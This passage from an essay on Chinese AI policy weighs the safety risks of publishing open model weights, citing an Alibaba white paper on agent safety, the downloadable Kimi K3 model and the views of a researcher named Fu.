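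Alibaba's advice on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, is similar. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported on a white paper that Alibaba published with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Zhang Rong, who heads safety at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, compared agents that users build themselves to a safe left outside the front door, and said that finished products with built-in protection were more secure. In the white paper, Alibaba also promises to share internally tested technology, including safety technology, with the industry as a public good. A company can publish its safety tools and still keep its most powerful models closed.

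A defender of open models can reply that one more release adds little risk if similar models are already available. This is a good argument for most small and medium-sized models. It is weaker for a model clearly more capable than anything people can already download, because the first such release adds most of the risk.

Leaving each company to decide whether to publish its models also creates a problem. By 2026 anyone could download the very large Chinese model Kimi K3. Storing its 2.8 trillion parameters at half a byte each takes 1.4 terabytes, which is too much for an ordinary laptop, but a criminal group could rent servers to run it. Once one developer publishes such a model, its rivals improve safety less by withholding theirs, and they still lose users. Restraint is therefore a public good too, and the 2024 report's argument for coordination applies to decisions not to publish as well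 as to shared safety research, though the 2025 agenda doesn't make that argument.

In April 2026 ModelScope published a report with a stronger claim about the safety benefits of open source. Fu isn't in its listed writing group, so the claim shouldn't be attributed to him.

Fu's only documented remarks of his own on open models date from July 2026, when he told journalists in Chengdu that these models help small firms compete and show promise in cyber defence. He has no documented answer to the recall problem, and it is unknown whether he agrees with his employer that the most capable models should stay closed.
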